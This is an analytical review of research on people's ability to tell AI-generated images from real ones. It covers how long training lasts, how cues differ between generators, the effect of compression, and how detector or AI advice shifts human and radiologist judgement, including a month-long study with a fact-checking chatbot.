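A test can easily miss a small decline. The 342 people were split into ten groups, so each comparison rested on about 34 people, who had answered only ten questions in each format. If someone is right 75% of the time, the difference between their scores on two sets of ten questions has a standard deviation of about 19 points from chance alone. The average over 34 people has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so after correction for 20 comparisons, a fall would need to reach about ten points to be significant. This is a rough estimate, and reusing the same images probably made the scores somewhat steadier. But in half of the conditions, the lesson had raised accuracy by less than ten points, so people could have forgotten all of it without producing a significant result.

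Scores fell most among people who took the general lesson and judged pairs with StyleGAN2 faces. Those who returned five months later scored 69.0%, down from 76.3% after the lesson. Their whole group had started at 62%, so they may have lost about half of what they gained. Scores rose most in the one condition where the lesson had done clear harm, single images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 after the general lesson. The people who returned went from 79.8% to 86.2%, close to the 88.0% that the whole group had scored before any lesson. They may have forgotten bad advice, but chance could also explain the rise.

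The 20 results together are stronger evidence of retention than any one of them. The lessons raised accuracy by almost nine points on average, so if people had forgotten everything, average scores should have fallen by about that much. Scores did not fall that far in any condition. The specific lesson on StyleGAN3 produced the biggest gain, raising accuracy on pairs from 66.5% to 89.2%. Even a fall of 7.3 points would have left about two thirds of that gain.

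About 35% of participants did not return, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject and so more likely to remember the lesson. In the two conditions just described, however, the returners' scores right after the lesson were close to those of their whole group, about two points higher in one condition and about one point lower in the other. Participants who remembered the reused images could have repeated their earlier answers, but this is probably a minor problem, since few people would remember a stranger's face for five months. The new images avoid this problem, but they may have been easier or harder than the old ones, so Guo and colleagues treat those results as descriptive only.

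The lack of an untrained group is a bigger problem. Over five months, people could have forgotten part of the lesson but kept the same scores by learning from AI-generated pictures they saw online.

The Southampton researchers did have an untrained group, but they followed people for only 20 days. In two of the four experiments in *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*, people did either a shortened version of the training or a control task, then took one test immediately and another after the 20 days. The trained people scored above chance both times, whereas people who did the control task scored below chance. The later test was a surprise, according to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026), so they had no reason to rehearse.

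The full training takes 15 to 20 minutes. Trainees first learn not to assume that well-proportioned, familiar-looking faces are human. They then learn to use signs that people often overlook, such as a polished image (more likely AI) or a quirky one (more likely real). Finally, they learn to ignore smooth skin and smiling, which do not help distinguish real faces from AI ones. After training, people caught more AI faces and mistook fewer real faces for AI, so the training did more than make them suspicious.

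Scoring above chance after 20 days doesn't mean that people kept most of their sensitivity. A group whose d′ had dropped from 0.6 to 0.2 could still score above chance, despite losing two thirds of its sensitivity. The comparison with untrained people shows that some of the benefit lasted, but not how much.

### Why cues go out of date

Guo and colleagues documented how much cues differ between generators by examining 500 real photographs and 100 faces from each of their five generators. They grouped the visible errors by whether they affected the face, the overall style, the background, or accessories such as earrings and glasses. The table shows how often some of these errors appeared. For accessories, the figures count only images that contained the accessory.

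| Sign | StyleGAN2 (2020) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings that do not match | over 50% | 20–50% | none |
| Glasses with mismatched sides | over 50% | none | none |
| Wrong number or shape of teeth | up to 20% | none | none |
| Over-smooth skin | none | over 50% | up to 20% |
| Over-perfect, idealised look | none | over 50% | over 50% |

The StyleGAN2 faces had 13 of the 18 types of sign in the full list, and the GPT-5 faces had five. Only two types appeared in both: hair that merges with the skin and an overly simple background. A different annotator labelled each generator's images, so small differences may reflect how strict each annotator was, even though a co-author reviewed the labels. Differences in strictness are very unlikely to explain why a sign appeared in most faces from one generator and in none from another.

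People are slow to notice when cues become outdated. Gilbert (2026), in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, describes research from two Australian universities in which people relied on outdated cues and were overconfident. Scientific American notes that changing the prompt can also remove a cue, even with the same generator.

People found the newest images easier to spot partly because their idealised look is more visible than StyleGAN's small, local errors. One of those errors, a pattern of tiny ovals and diamonds in the skin of StyleGAN3 faces, is hard to see without magnifying the image.

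The choice of real photographs probably also contributed. Guo and colleagues took theirs from a collection of Flickr portraits, and Chen and colleagues explain that StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 were trained on the same collection. StyleGAN faces therefore resemble the real photographs in the test, with similar framing and lighting. GPT-5's portraits look more like magazine pictures, which stand out among Flickr snapshots. People might find them much harder to pick out among professional studio portraits, and a trained viewer who had learned to treat polish as a sign of a fake might reject many of the real ones.

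This also complicates the argument by Dawel and colleagues that overall impressions may outlast artifacts. That may be true of averageness, but other overall impressions vary between generators. The idealised look was absent from all the StyleGAN faces in the taxonomy and present in most of the GPT-5 ones.

Outdated cues can be harmful as well as useless. The general lesson's effect on how people judged Stable Diffusion images suggests this risk, because the lesson taught them to check for several errors that those images rarely or never contain. Some real photographs appear to have such errors, so people who check for them mistake more real photographs for fakes and catch few additional fakes. A lesson written for last year's generators would probably have the same effect on people judging this year's images.

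### Faces from a generator the lesson left out

Each specific lesson covered the generator that the trainee would then be tested on, but someone looking at a picture online usually does not know which generator made it, if any did. Guo and colleagues did not test people on a generator missing from their lesson, so their experiment cannot show how well the skill transfers to other generators.

Chen and colleagues did run such a test, with two closely related generators. The synthetic faces in their lessons all came from StyleGAN3, but their tests also included StyleGAN2 faces. After one lesson, people recognized about 84% of the StyleGAN3 faces as synthetic, up from 68%, and about 59% of the StyleGAN2 faces, up from 36%. They concluded that the skill had not transferred properly, because people were still much worse at recognizing StyleGAN2 faces.

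Their results support a more hopeful reading. The StyleGAN2 faces were harder from the start, so the gap after training is weak evidence about transfer. The gain is better evidence, and it was larger for the generator that the lesson left out, at about 22 points compared with 16. After accounting for participants' increased suspicion of real photographs, d′ rose by about 0.45 for StyleGAN2 and 0.40 for StyleGAN3, calculated from the group averages. On these figures, nearly all of the benefit carried over.

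However, the two generators are closely related and were trained on the same photographs, and the taxonomy lists the same 13 types of error for both. Transfer from StyleGAN3 to GPT-5 would be a much harder test because they share few errors. Training on overall impressions has not been shown to transfer that far either. Amy Dawel told the Australian National University that her team is still working on making the benefits last.

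### Images that have been shared or photographed

A picture can also lose its cues after it is generated. Social media platforms compress uploaded images, and some pictures reach viewers as a photograph of a screen or a scan of a printed page. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, tested 192 people on images with this kind of damage. Each person judged 120 pictures, half of them real. One third were originals, one third had been sent two to six times through services such as WhatsApp and X, and the rest were scans or photographs of a print, screen or projection. One group saw everyday scenes, and the other saw news subjects such as wars, disasters and political events.

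Everyone then looked at two more example images, in original and damaged versions, and took the test again. The d′ values are calculated from the group averages.

| Images | AI-generated images caught | Real photographs recognised | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, original | 65% → 66% | 82% → 85% | 1.3 → 1.5 |
| Everyday, re-shared | 47% → 66% | 72% → 79% | 0.5 → 1.2 |
| Everyday, scanned or photographed | 42% → 63% | 84% → 80% | 0.8 → 1.2 |
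| News, original | 46% → 59% | 84% → 80% | 0.9 → 1.0 |
| News, re-shared | 23% → 42% | 79% → 82% | 0.1 → 0.7 |
| News, scanned or photographed | 29% → 38% | 65% → 87% | −0.2 → 0.8 |

Before seeing the examples, people could barely tell real from fake in re-shared news pictures, where mistakes may matter most. This may be partly because they mistook the effects of compression for signs of AI generation. Compression affects texture, edges and clarity in real photographs too, yet those qualities made up 52% of people's reasons for calling a re-shared image AI-generated, compared with about 26% for original images.

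After seeing the examples, people improved much more on the damaged images than on the originals. They may have learned what compression does to a picture and stopped treating those effects as signs of AI. But two examples seem like very few to produce gains this large, and the experiment had no group that took both tests without seeing the examples. Some of the improvement probably came from having just judged 120 pictures. Li and colleagues did not test whether the improvement lasted.

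Damage like this probably makes the lessons from Guo and colleagues less useful. Their participants judged sharp images about a thousand pixels wide. A skin pattern visible only under magnification is unlikely to survive several rounds of compression, so someone could remember the StyleGAN3 lesson perfectly and still be unable to use it.

### Months without practice

People usually lose some of a trained skill when they stop using it. In 1998 the psychologist Winfred Arthur and his colleagues combined results from 53 papers and found almost no loss immediately after training, but a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. Skills that depended on thinking and accuracy faded more than physical or speed-based skills.

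The skill of judging images seems to have lasted for five months, although one might expect a skill that depends on accuracy to fade fairly quickly. This may be because there was little to remember. "Look for skin that is too smooth" is easier to retain than the steps of a complicated procedure. People also presumably went on seeing pictures online, which gave them chances to use what they had learned. They had no formal practice, but they may have kept looking closely at images, whereas someone who leaves the decision to a detector might stop.

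Ordinary forgetting alone would therefore be unlikely to explain a drop in people's unaided accuracy within a few weeks of starting to use a detector. Over several years, lack of practice may do more harm by keeping people from learning new cues than by making them forget old ones. Someone who learned to spot StyleGAN2 faces and then relied on a detector until GPT-5 arrived might still remember to check whether the earrings match, but they always matched in the GPT-5 faces that Guo and colleagues examined.

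## How a detector's verdict changes a person's judgement

People who check a picture with a detector weigh its verdict against what they see in the image. In experiments, the verdict determines only some of their answers. They accept many wrong verdicts and reject many right ones, mostly because they cannot tell which verdicts are right.

### Weighing the verdict

How much a verdict should count depends on how often the detector errs in each direction. Suppose it labels a share H of AI-generated images "AI-generated" and wrongly gives the same label to a share F of real photographs. A viewer who has looked at the picture already has some odds in mind that it is AI-generated, and the verdict should multiply those odds:

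after "AI-generated": new odds = old odds × H / F

after "real": new odds = old odds × (1 − H) / (1 − F)

If a detector labels 80% of AI-generated images and 10% of real images "AI-generated", that label multiplies the odds that an image is AI-generated by 8, and the label "real" divides them by 4.5. Someone who thought the image twice as likely to be real should, after seeing the label "AI-generated", think it four times as likely to be AI-generated. Someone who put the odds at 20 to 1 that it was real, perhaps because she knows the street it shows, should still think it real, at 2.5 to 1. This calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the viewer's. If the same glossy finish misleads both, the viewer should give the verdict less weight.

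In signal detection theory, a viewer who follows this rule shifts her threshold for calling a picture fake after each verdict, but still sees the picture as well as before. A verdict can also make her look less carefully, and so see less, if she expects the detector to settle the question. She can accept a wrong verdict either because she gives it too much weight or because she doesn't look carefully enough.

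Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, measured the weighing directly, though with text instead of images. Students estimated how much of a news article a person had written, where the language model GPT-2 had supplied the rest. They then saw an estimate from ChatGPT or from a fellow student and could revise their own. The weight of the advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

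so a student who moves from 40% to 60% after advice of 80% has given it a weight of 0.5. Students gave ChatGPT more weight than they gave one another. When the advice was far from their first estimate, they were more likely to move at all but covered a smaller part of the distance. Their accuracy improved mainly when the advice was good and they used it.

A viewer who has to answer "real" or "AI-generated" cannot adjust an answer partway toward the detector's verdict. Partial trust in the detector is therefore visible only across many images, as the share of answers that the verdict determines.

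### Wrong alarms and missed fakes

An error of commission is accepting a false alarm, as when a viewer rejects a genuine photograph because the detector labelled it AI-generated. An error of omission is missing a fake because the detector raised no alarm. People can make errors of omission without choosing to consult a detector. Instagram, for instance, labels some AI-generated pictures, and a viewer may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real.

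Researchers who study automation call acting on an alarm "compliance" and not acting when there is no alarm "reliance". Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, measured the two separately for images. They recruited 400 Americans and analysed the answers of 390, each of whom judged 32 faces with one fictitious detector and 32 with another. The researchers told participants that one detector wrongly flagged 30% of real faces and the other 3%, but both performed at chance, giving the right verdict on exactly half of the real faces and half of the synthetic ones.

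Half the participants first read two accounts of crimes committed with deepfakes. The table shows how often people followed each kind of verdict.

| Participants and detector | Followed "synthetic" | Followed "real" | Effect of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crime accounts, 3% false alarms | 59% | 67% | 26 points |
| No crime accounts, 30% false alarms | 53% | 74% | 27 points |
| Crime accounts, 3% false alarms | 57% | 70% | 27 points |
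| Crime accounts, 30% false alarms | 63% | 72% | 35 points |

The last column measures the detector's influence. It is the sum of the other two columns minus 100, because the two would add up to 100 for someone who ignored the detector. For example, someone who called 60% of all faces real regardless of the verdict would appear to follow 60% of the "real" verdicts and 40% of the "synthetic" ones. In the first row, people answered "synthetic" 59% of the time after a "synthetic" verdict and 33% of the time after a "real" one, a difference of 26 points. Worthless verdicts therefore determined between a quarter and a third of the answers.

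On average, these people rated their trust in the detectors just below the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7, at 3.6 for one and 3.8 for the other. Their trust scores did not predict how often they followed a verdict, so a person's stated distrust is poor evidence that a detector doesn't affect their answers.

The higher figures for "real" verdicts do not establish that people discount warnings and find an image more believable once software has passed it, although Zhou and colleagues interpret them that way. The gap between the two columns is arithmetically the same as an overall tendency to answer "real", and people show that tendency with StyleGAN2 faces, which the experiment used, even without help. The experiment had no unaided round for comparison, so nobody can say how much of the tendency came from the detector.

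The stated error rates changed people's behaviour only slightly. If both detectors caught 80% of fakes, a "synthetic" verdict should multiply the odds of a fake by about 27 when the false-alarm rate is 3%, but by less than 3 when it is 30%. Yet people who had not read the crime accounts followed these verdicts 59% of the time at the lower rate and 53% at the higher one. They also followed "real" verdicts more often when told that the detector was prone to false alarms. The researchers had not told them how many fakes the detectors missed, so they may have assumed that a detector which flags too much misses few fakes.

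People who had read the crime accounts preferred "synthetic" verdicts from the less careful detector, whereas the others preferred them from the more careful one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a sense of danger makes people favour a detector that over-reports synthetic images. However, these readers rated the danger no higher than the others did, so the reversal is hard to explain.

### When people change their answer

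Other experiments ask people for an answer before showing them the verdict, to see whether the verdict changes their minds. Farooq and de Vreese (2025), in *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, showed 292 people in Britain ten images each, half of them AI-generated. The images had circulated as disinformation or resembled ones that had. Each image disappeared after ten seconds. Participants gave their answer and their confidence in it, saw the verdict of Hive Moderation, a commercial detector, and could then change their answer.

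Participants changed 34% of their answers for images that looked less realistic and 41% for images that looked more realistic. Each extra point of confidence in their original answer, on a seven-point scale, cut the odds of a change by about 18%. Younger people and people who thought well of AI changed their answers more often.

Farooq and de Vreese conclude that people rely on a detector when an image looks realistic. But their analysis counted every image, including those on which the person and the detector already agreed. Participants had initially identified 67% of the less realistic AI-generated images correctly, but only 54% of the realistic ones, so they had more mistakes to correct with realistic images. The result for confidence has the same problem if unsure people were wrong more often. The detector was also right about every image in the experiment, so the results cannot show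 whether people would have accepted a mistake.

Guarnera, Zangara and colleagues, in *Human Behavior and Emerging Technologies*, looked at mistaken advice. Their participants distinguished AI-generated images from photographs with 47% to 55% accuracy, close to guessing. They often changed their minds to agree with an algorithm's suggestion, even when it was wrong, and men did so more than women. The researchers also found what they call impostor bias, a readiness to doubt images even when they are authentic.

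Poor accuracy and a tendency to suspect fakes probably make each other worse. A viewer who performs at chance thinks an image is about equally likely to be real or fake, so almost any verdict from a detector will tip their answer. If that viewer also tends to suspect fakes, they will resist the detector less when it wrongly calls a real image fake than when it wrongly calls a fake image real.

People who change their answer after seeing a detector's verdict may have looked at the picture again rather than simply accepted the verdict. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they changed a rating after seeing an AI's output. Some said the output showed them something they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When they kept their rating but changed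 their confidence in it, the main reason was trust in the AI. Farooq and de Vreese's participants could not look again because the image had already disappeared.

### Radiologists given wrong advice

The clearest clinical estimate of automation bias comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), an experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, while a supposed AI system suggested a category. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), 11 of the radiologists were inexperienced, 11 were moderately experienced, and five were very experienced, averaging more than 15 years of practice.

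A simple model separates how much these radiologists deferred from how good they were. Suppose a radiologist adopts the suggested category in a share w of cases, whatever it is, and otherwise gives her own answer, which is right in a share a of cases. Then

accuracy with right advice = w + (1 − w)a

accuracy with wrong advice = (1 − w)a

and the difference between them is w. This w is the same quantity as the last column of the table for Zhou and colleagues. The first two columns below are the measured results, and the last two follow from the model.

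| Radiologists | Right advice | Wrong advice | Share of suggestions adopted (w) | Own accuracy (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37% | 72% |

The three groups scored almost the same when the advice was right, so their differences in skill became clear only when it was wrong. On these estimates, experience helped because the veterans adopted fewer suggestions and were more often correct when they used their own judgement. They still got fewer than half of the mammograms that came with wrong advice right.

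The estimates assume that the mammograms given wrong AI advice were no harder to read than the rest. The researchers could not check this because, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, they did not compare the results with readings done without AI. Accuracy was 79.7% when the advice was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, but without that comparison, the difference does not measure how much wrong advice lowered accuracy on any given mammogram.

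*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, gives other reasons not to apply the figures to a clinic. The system was a simulation, no patient depended on the answers, and its 12 errors in 40 cases were far more than a system in clinical use would make.

The high error rate certainly exaggerates the total harm. If the inexperienced radiologists behaved the same way at both error rates, they would average about 62% correct with 30% of suggestions wrong and about 77% with 5% wrong. It is less clear whether the high error rate also exaggerates deference, because radiologists who notice frequent errors may grow wary, and would then follow a system that seldom errs even more readily. The researchers also chose where the simulated errors fell, whereas a real system tends to fail on particular kinds of image. People will catch fewer of its mistakes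 than this experiment suggests if they find those images hard too, and more if they find them easy.

An error rate of 30% is more plausible for image detectors. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2022), two of the detectors used alongside participants were right only about 50% and 60% of the time. The protection that experience gives radiologists also applies less here, because few people who look at pictures online have comparable training.

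### Later experiments on alarms and silence

Newer studies suggest that experience protects people better from an AI's false alarms than from its misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% of cases as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the unchanged result for the most experienced readers is weak evidence that false alarms don't affect them.

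The absence of an AI warning misled experienced people too. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten mammogram readers from the British breast-screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% alone and 39% with the AI. Their eyes settled less often and for less time on the cancers the AI had not marked, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They seem to have searched less, which would leave them with less evidence to weigh.

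Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the same readers coped well with false alarms, probably because an alarm in a mammogram marks a spot that the reader can inspect and dismiss. When the AI misses something, it gives the reader no spot to inspect. Most image detectors give only a verdict on the whole picture, so even their false alarms are hard to check in this way.

Prompts can also direct attention usefully. RSNA (2025) describes another eye-tracking study, in which radiologists with AI support detected breast cancer more accurately and focused more on suspicious areas. Taib's test set contained unusually many AI errors, and the size of the drop is uncertain because the study had only ten readers.

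Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested radiologists with the real output of a commercial AI system, including its mistakes. Three radiologists, working in pairs, assessed mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Six weeks later they assessed the same mammograms with the AI's output on the screen. The share of cancers they caught fell from 81% to 75%, but the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose from 67% to 86%. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers they had caught before and caught 16 they had missed.

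By signal detection measures, the radiologists became better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, even though the lost cancers look like automation bias. Their d′, which measures this ability, rose from about 1.3 to 1.75 when calculated from these rates. Their response bias (c) went from −0.2 to +0.2, a shift from leaning towards "cancer" to leaning towards "healthy". The manufacturer's system was set for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and it shifted the radiologists towards its higher threshold for raising alarms. In their individual readings, they changed 168 assessments from suspicious to clear and only six the other way. About two thirds of the changes to "clear" were correct.

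Some of these changes would have happened without AI, since people who judge the same images twice do not always give the same answers. The readings with AI also always came second. Even so, the result suggests that studies should count the errors a detector prevents as well as those it causes. A detector that rarely labels images as fake could make people miss more fakes and still improve their judgement overall.

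People who know that AI can be wrong still seem to be misled by its errors. Sánchez describes a 2026 trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with serious errors in three of six written cases reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it could not test whether the course had reduced the effect.

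### Ignoring good advice

People also reject advice that would have helped them. In an experiment with 1,560 people, Boyd and colleagues had each participant judge 18 faces alone and then 18 more with some form of AI help. One third of the faces were real, and the rest came from six image generators current at the time. Without help, participants were right about 56% of the time.

To compare ways of presenting the AI's help, the study showed some participants a sentence with its verdict, others a heatmap (a coloured overlay marking the parts of the face that had most influenced the AI), and others both. The verdict alone raised accuracy to 59%, or 61% with the better of two models. Heatmaps did not help, either alone or with the verdict. People who saw both agreed with the AI more often than people who saw only the verdict, but they were less accurate because the models they followed were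 often wrong.

Boyd and colleagues then invented an "AI" that was right 90% of the time and showed its verdicts to 50 new people. Anyone who simply copied it would have scored 90%. The participants scored 63%. If they used the verdict in a share w of cases and otherwise judged as well as people did alone, then

0.90w + 0.565(1 − w) = 0.632

which gives a w of about 0.2. They let an excellent detector decide only one answer in five. Another 50 people, who saw a note that the AI was correct 90% of the time, scored 65%, for a w of about a quarter.

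Boyd and colleagues conclude that a note stating the detector's accuracy builds trust, but their comparison is too small to support this. With 50 people in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of two points. Some people read a false note, which gave the 90% detector's accuracy as 60% or a 60% detector's accuracy as 90%. The false notes changed people's agreement with the AI by three or four points, which is also within the range of chance.

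Participants responded to how accurate the detector actually was. When Boyd and colleagues showed people verdicts from an invented AI that was wrong nine times out of ten, they scored about 57%, the same as on their own. Someone who had worked out how bad the AI was could have scored 90% by answering the opposite of each verdict. People seem to have sensed that the verdicts did not fit what they saw and ignored them rather than reversing them.

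Experts can also fail to benefit from good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one, so physicians could not easily tell when to accept the model's answer. The trial did not test that explanation.

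In *How humans impair automated deception detection performance*, software distinguished truthful statements from lies with 69% accuracy. When human judges could overrule it, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The judges tended to assume that people were telling the truth, which cancelled out the software's advantage.

Over-reliance and under-reliance can come from the same habit. A viewer who lets the detector decide a quarter of the answers, without knowing when it is right, will accept some of its mistakes (over-reliance) and reject many of its correct verdicts (under-reliance). Telling that viewer to trust the detector more would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. To reduce both, the viewer has to follow correct verdicts more often than wrong ones, which takes some independent ability to judge the picture or other evidence about it. Some interfaces can encourage people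 to use that ability, but sometimes a person would do better to defer to the detector.

### Why deference does not prove that skill is lost

None of these experiments shows that a detector has damaged anyone's skill, because they measured people's answers while the advice was in front of them. Taib's readers had ability that they did not fully use when they had the AI's advice. They missed most of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, but the median reader found 71% of those cancers when working alone.

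In an experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice lowered the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This drop does not imply that advice from either source had eroded their skill.

Low skill can also make people more likely to defer. In Dratsch's experiment, the inexperienced radiologists adopted more suggestions than the veterans, and they were less skilled before it began. If a survey found that heavy users of detectors were poor at judging images without help, that might be because people who find the task hard are more likely to seek help. Researchers would need the users' earlier scores to distinguish this from deskilling.

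Deference could still erode people's skill over time if they get less practice examining images or learn the wrong lessons from the detector's mistakes. This loss would show only in how they judge images once they no longer have the detector.

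## What happened to people's own judgement after a month of AI help

Only one study has tracked how well people spot AI-generated news after repeated help from a chatbot. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 adults for a month. When participants judged new items straight after talking to the chatbot, their accuracy was 15 percentage points lower at the end of the month than at the start. This is weaker evidence of lost skill than it seems, because everyone in the study used the chatbot and accuracy measured before each day's chat fell by less than half as much.

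### How the study worked

The researchers recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain. Of these, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, leaving 67 who completed 40-minute sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4.

Each item was a picture with a news caption. Half the items were real and half were AI-generated. In every session, people first judged four items alone. They then discussed the same four with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and judged them again. Each discussion could run up to nine exchanges per item. Finally, they judged four new items alone.

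The chatbot could search the web for the caption and was instructed to persuade people of the right answer. Rani and colleagues had tested it on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong. The study therefore shows the effects of an adviser that is nearly always right, unlike real detectors.

People followed this chatbot's advice closely. They changed 81% of their wrong first answers after the conversation and kept 99% of their right ones. Combined with an average gain of 21 points, those rates imply that accuracy rose from about 73% to about 94%. In the earlier experiments with image detectors, a verdict without an explanation determined only a fifth to a third of people's answers. People are probably more likely to follow a chatbot that argues for its answer and cites evidence.

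### What changed over the month

The chatbot raised people's accuracy by 22 points at week 0, 15 at week 2 and 26 at week 4. The table shows how their accuracy without it changed. Figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from the average change per fortnight.

| Unaided accuracy | Change from week 0 to week 4 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | −6.8 points | −15.3 to +1.7 |
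| After the chat, all new items | −15.3 points | −24 to −7* |
| After the chat, fake items | −26 points* | −37 to −15* |
| After the chat, real items | −3 points* | −15 to +9* |

The fall before the chat was not statistically significant, and neither was the change on real items.

MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* misdescribed the 15-point fall as a decline in unassisted performance "compared to before the study started". The fall is measured from the end of the first session, when people had already discussed four items with the chatbot. Someone who scored 70% before her first chat, 78% just after it, and 63% after her last would show a 15-point fall, although she ended only seven points below where she began. The first row shows the change from people's accuracy before they had used the chatbot at all, a fall of 6.8 points that could be due to chance.

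Researchers have also described the result unclearly. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026), a paper about an AI fact-checking system, describes the result as a decline in unassisted detection "four weeks later". This wording suggests that people had gone a month without the chatbot, but they had used it minutes earlier.

The fall in accuracy after the chat seems to reflect a weaker ability to tell fake items from real ones, not only a growing habit of answering "real". Suppose people caught 75% of fakes and recognised 75% of real items after the first chat, which is a d′ of 1.35. Applying the changes in the table gives 49% and 72%, a d′ of 0.56. If people had only become more trusting, their accuracy on real items would have risen to about 92% as their accuracy on fakes fell. The starting levels are invented, though, and the comparison would be weaker if people already recognised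 nearly all the real items, because that accuracy would have had little room to rise.

### Did the chatbot cause the fall?

This study had no group without the chatbot, so it cannot measure the skilling effect. Trattner (2026) makes the same objection in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, and Rani and colleagues list the missing group among their study's limitations.

Scores can fall between sessions for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. In an experiment by Churina and colleagues, one group read unrelated news and received no help checking anything. When this group judged the same five claims again ten days later, its accuracy fell from 58% to 49%.

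The missing group could also hide harm, if practice without the chatbot would have improved people's scores.

The later fakes could also have been harder to spot. The researchers spread 49 items over three sessions, so each session had about eight fakes if no item was used twice. Some fakes fool many more people than others. If the share of people who catch a fake varies between fakes with a standard deviation of 20 points, the averages for two random sets of eight will typically differ by around ten points. Chance differences of this size are unlikely to explain the whole 26-point fall on fakes, but they could explain a good part of it. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between people but not between items, so the published result looks more certain than it is. Harder fakes would also explain why accuracy fell steeply on fakes and hardly at all on real items. Rani and colleagues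 suggest instead that people who had learned to trust the AI stopped scrutinising suspicious items.

Fatigue is a third possible explanation for the decline. By the last stage of a session, people might have had 36 exchanges with the chatbot. That was also true in the first session, so fatigue can explain the decline only if it grew between sessions, though people doing the same paid task for the third time may well have been keener to finish. The researchers counted words of agreement in people's messages and found that agreement with the chatbot rose from 21% to 29% over the month. They read this as growing reliance, but their list of agreement words includes "okay", "sure" and "yes", which people also type when they want to move on.

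Accuracy fell less before the chat than after it, as expected if the chatbot dulled people's judgement only for the next few minutes. Rani and colleagues infer that people partly recovered between sessions. The two falls differ by 8.5 points, but a rough calculation from the reported errors gives a plausible range of about −4 to +21 for that difference. The study therefore can't distinguish a temporary lapse after each chat from a smaller decline that affected both stages equally. The fall before the chat wasn't significant, but that isn't good evidence that people's skill was intact, because a loss of 15 points is still just within the plausible range for that fall.

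People's written comments don't settle the question. The researchers sorted the 67 participants into five types, including 14 "Dependency Developers" and eight "Growing Skeptics", but they illustrate both types with the same remark from one person, who had felt "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the stories. Another 18 people came to feel the AI was teaching them. MIT News says such people felt they were improving "even as their performance declined", but that decline is an average over all 67 participants, so these 18 did not necessarily get worse.

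### Headlines and pictures

Even if the chatbot caused the decline, the skill people lost may not have been visual. A person can reject an item because the hands in the picture look wrong, or because the caption describes something that could not have happened.

The chatbot worked mainly from the caption. In a small trial before the study, it judged every item correctly when it had both the picture and a web search. Its accuracy fell to 79% without the picture and to 43% without the search, partly because it declined to answer about a fifth of the time when it couldn't search. One fake showed the World Economic Forum at Davos, with a caption about the wealthy meeting to exploit the financial system. In the published conversation about it, the participant asked who runs the forum and why he founded it, and the chatbot answered at length without mentioning the picture.

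People in this study mostly relied on the AI to check stories against the news. Like judging a photograph, that task depends on staying alert to the possibility of a fake. But perceptual learning comes from looking closely at many images, and the conversations gave people little reason to look more or less closely than they would have alone. The result is a reason to worry that relying on image detectors erodes people's skill, but it is only indirect evidence.

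### The chatbot's style of conversation

Rani and colleagues also asked whether some conversations left people better prepared than others. They had an AI model label each conversation for 21 possible chatbot moves, such as asking guiding questions or playing devil's advocate, and then correlated each move with people's accuracy on fake items.

When the AI asked guiding questions, people tended to be slightly less accurate during the chat (correlation −0.18) but more accurate on new items afterwards (0.29). When it asked how confident they were, they tended to be less accurate afterwards (−0.42). MIT News described findings like these as the difference between AI as a coach and AI as a crutch.

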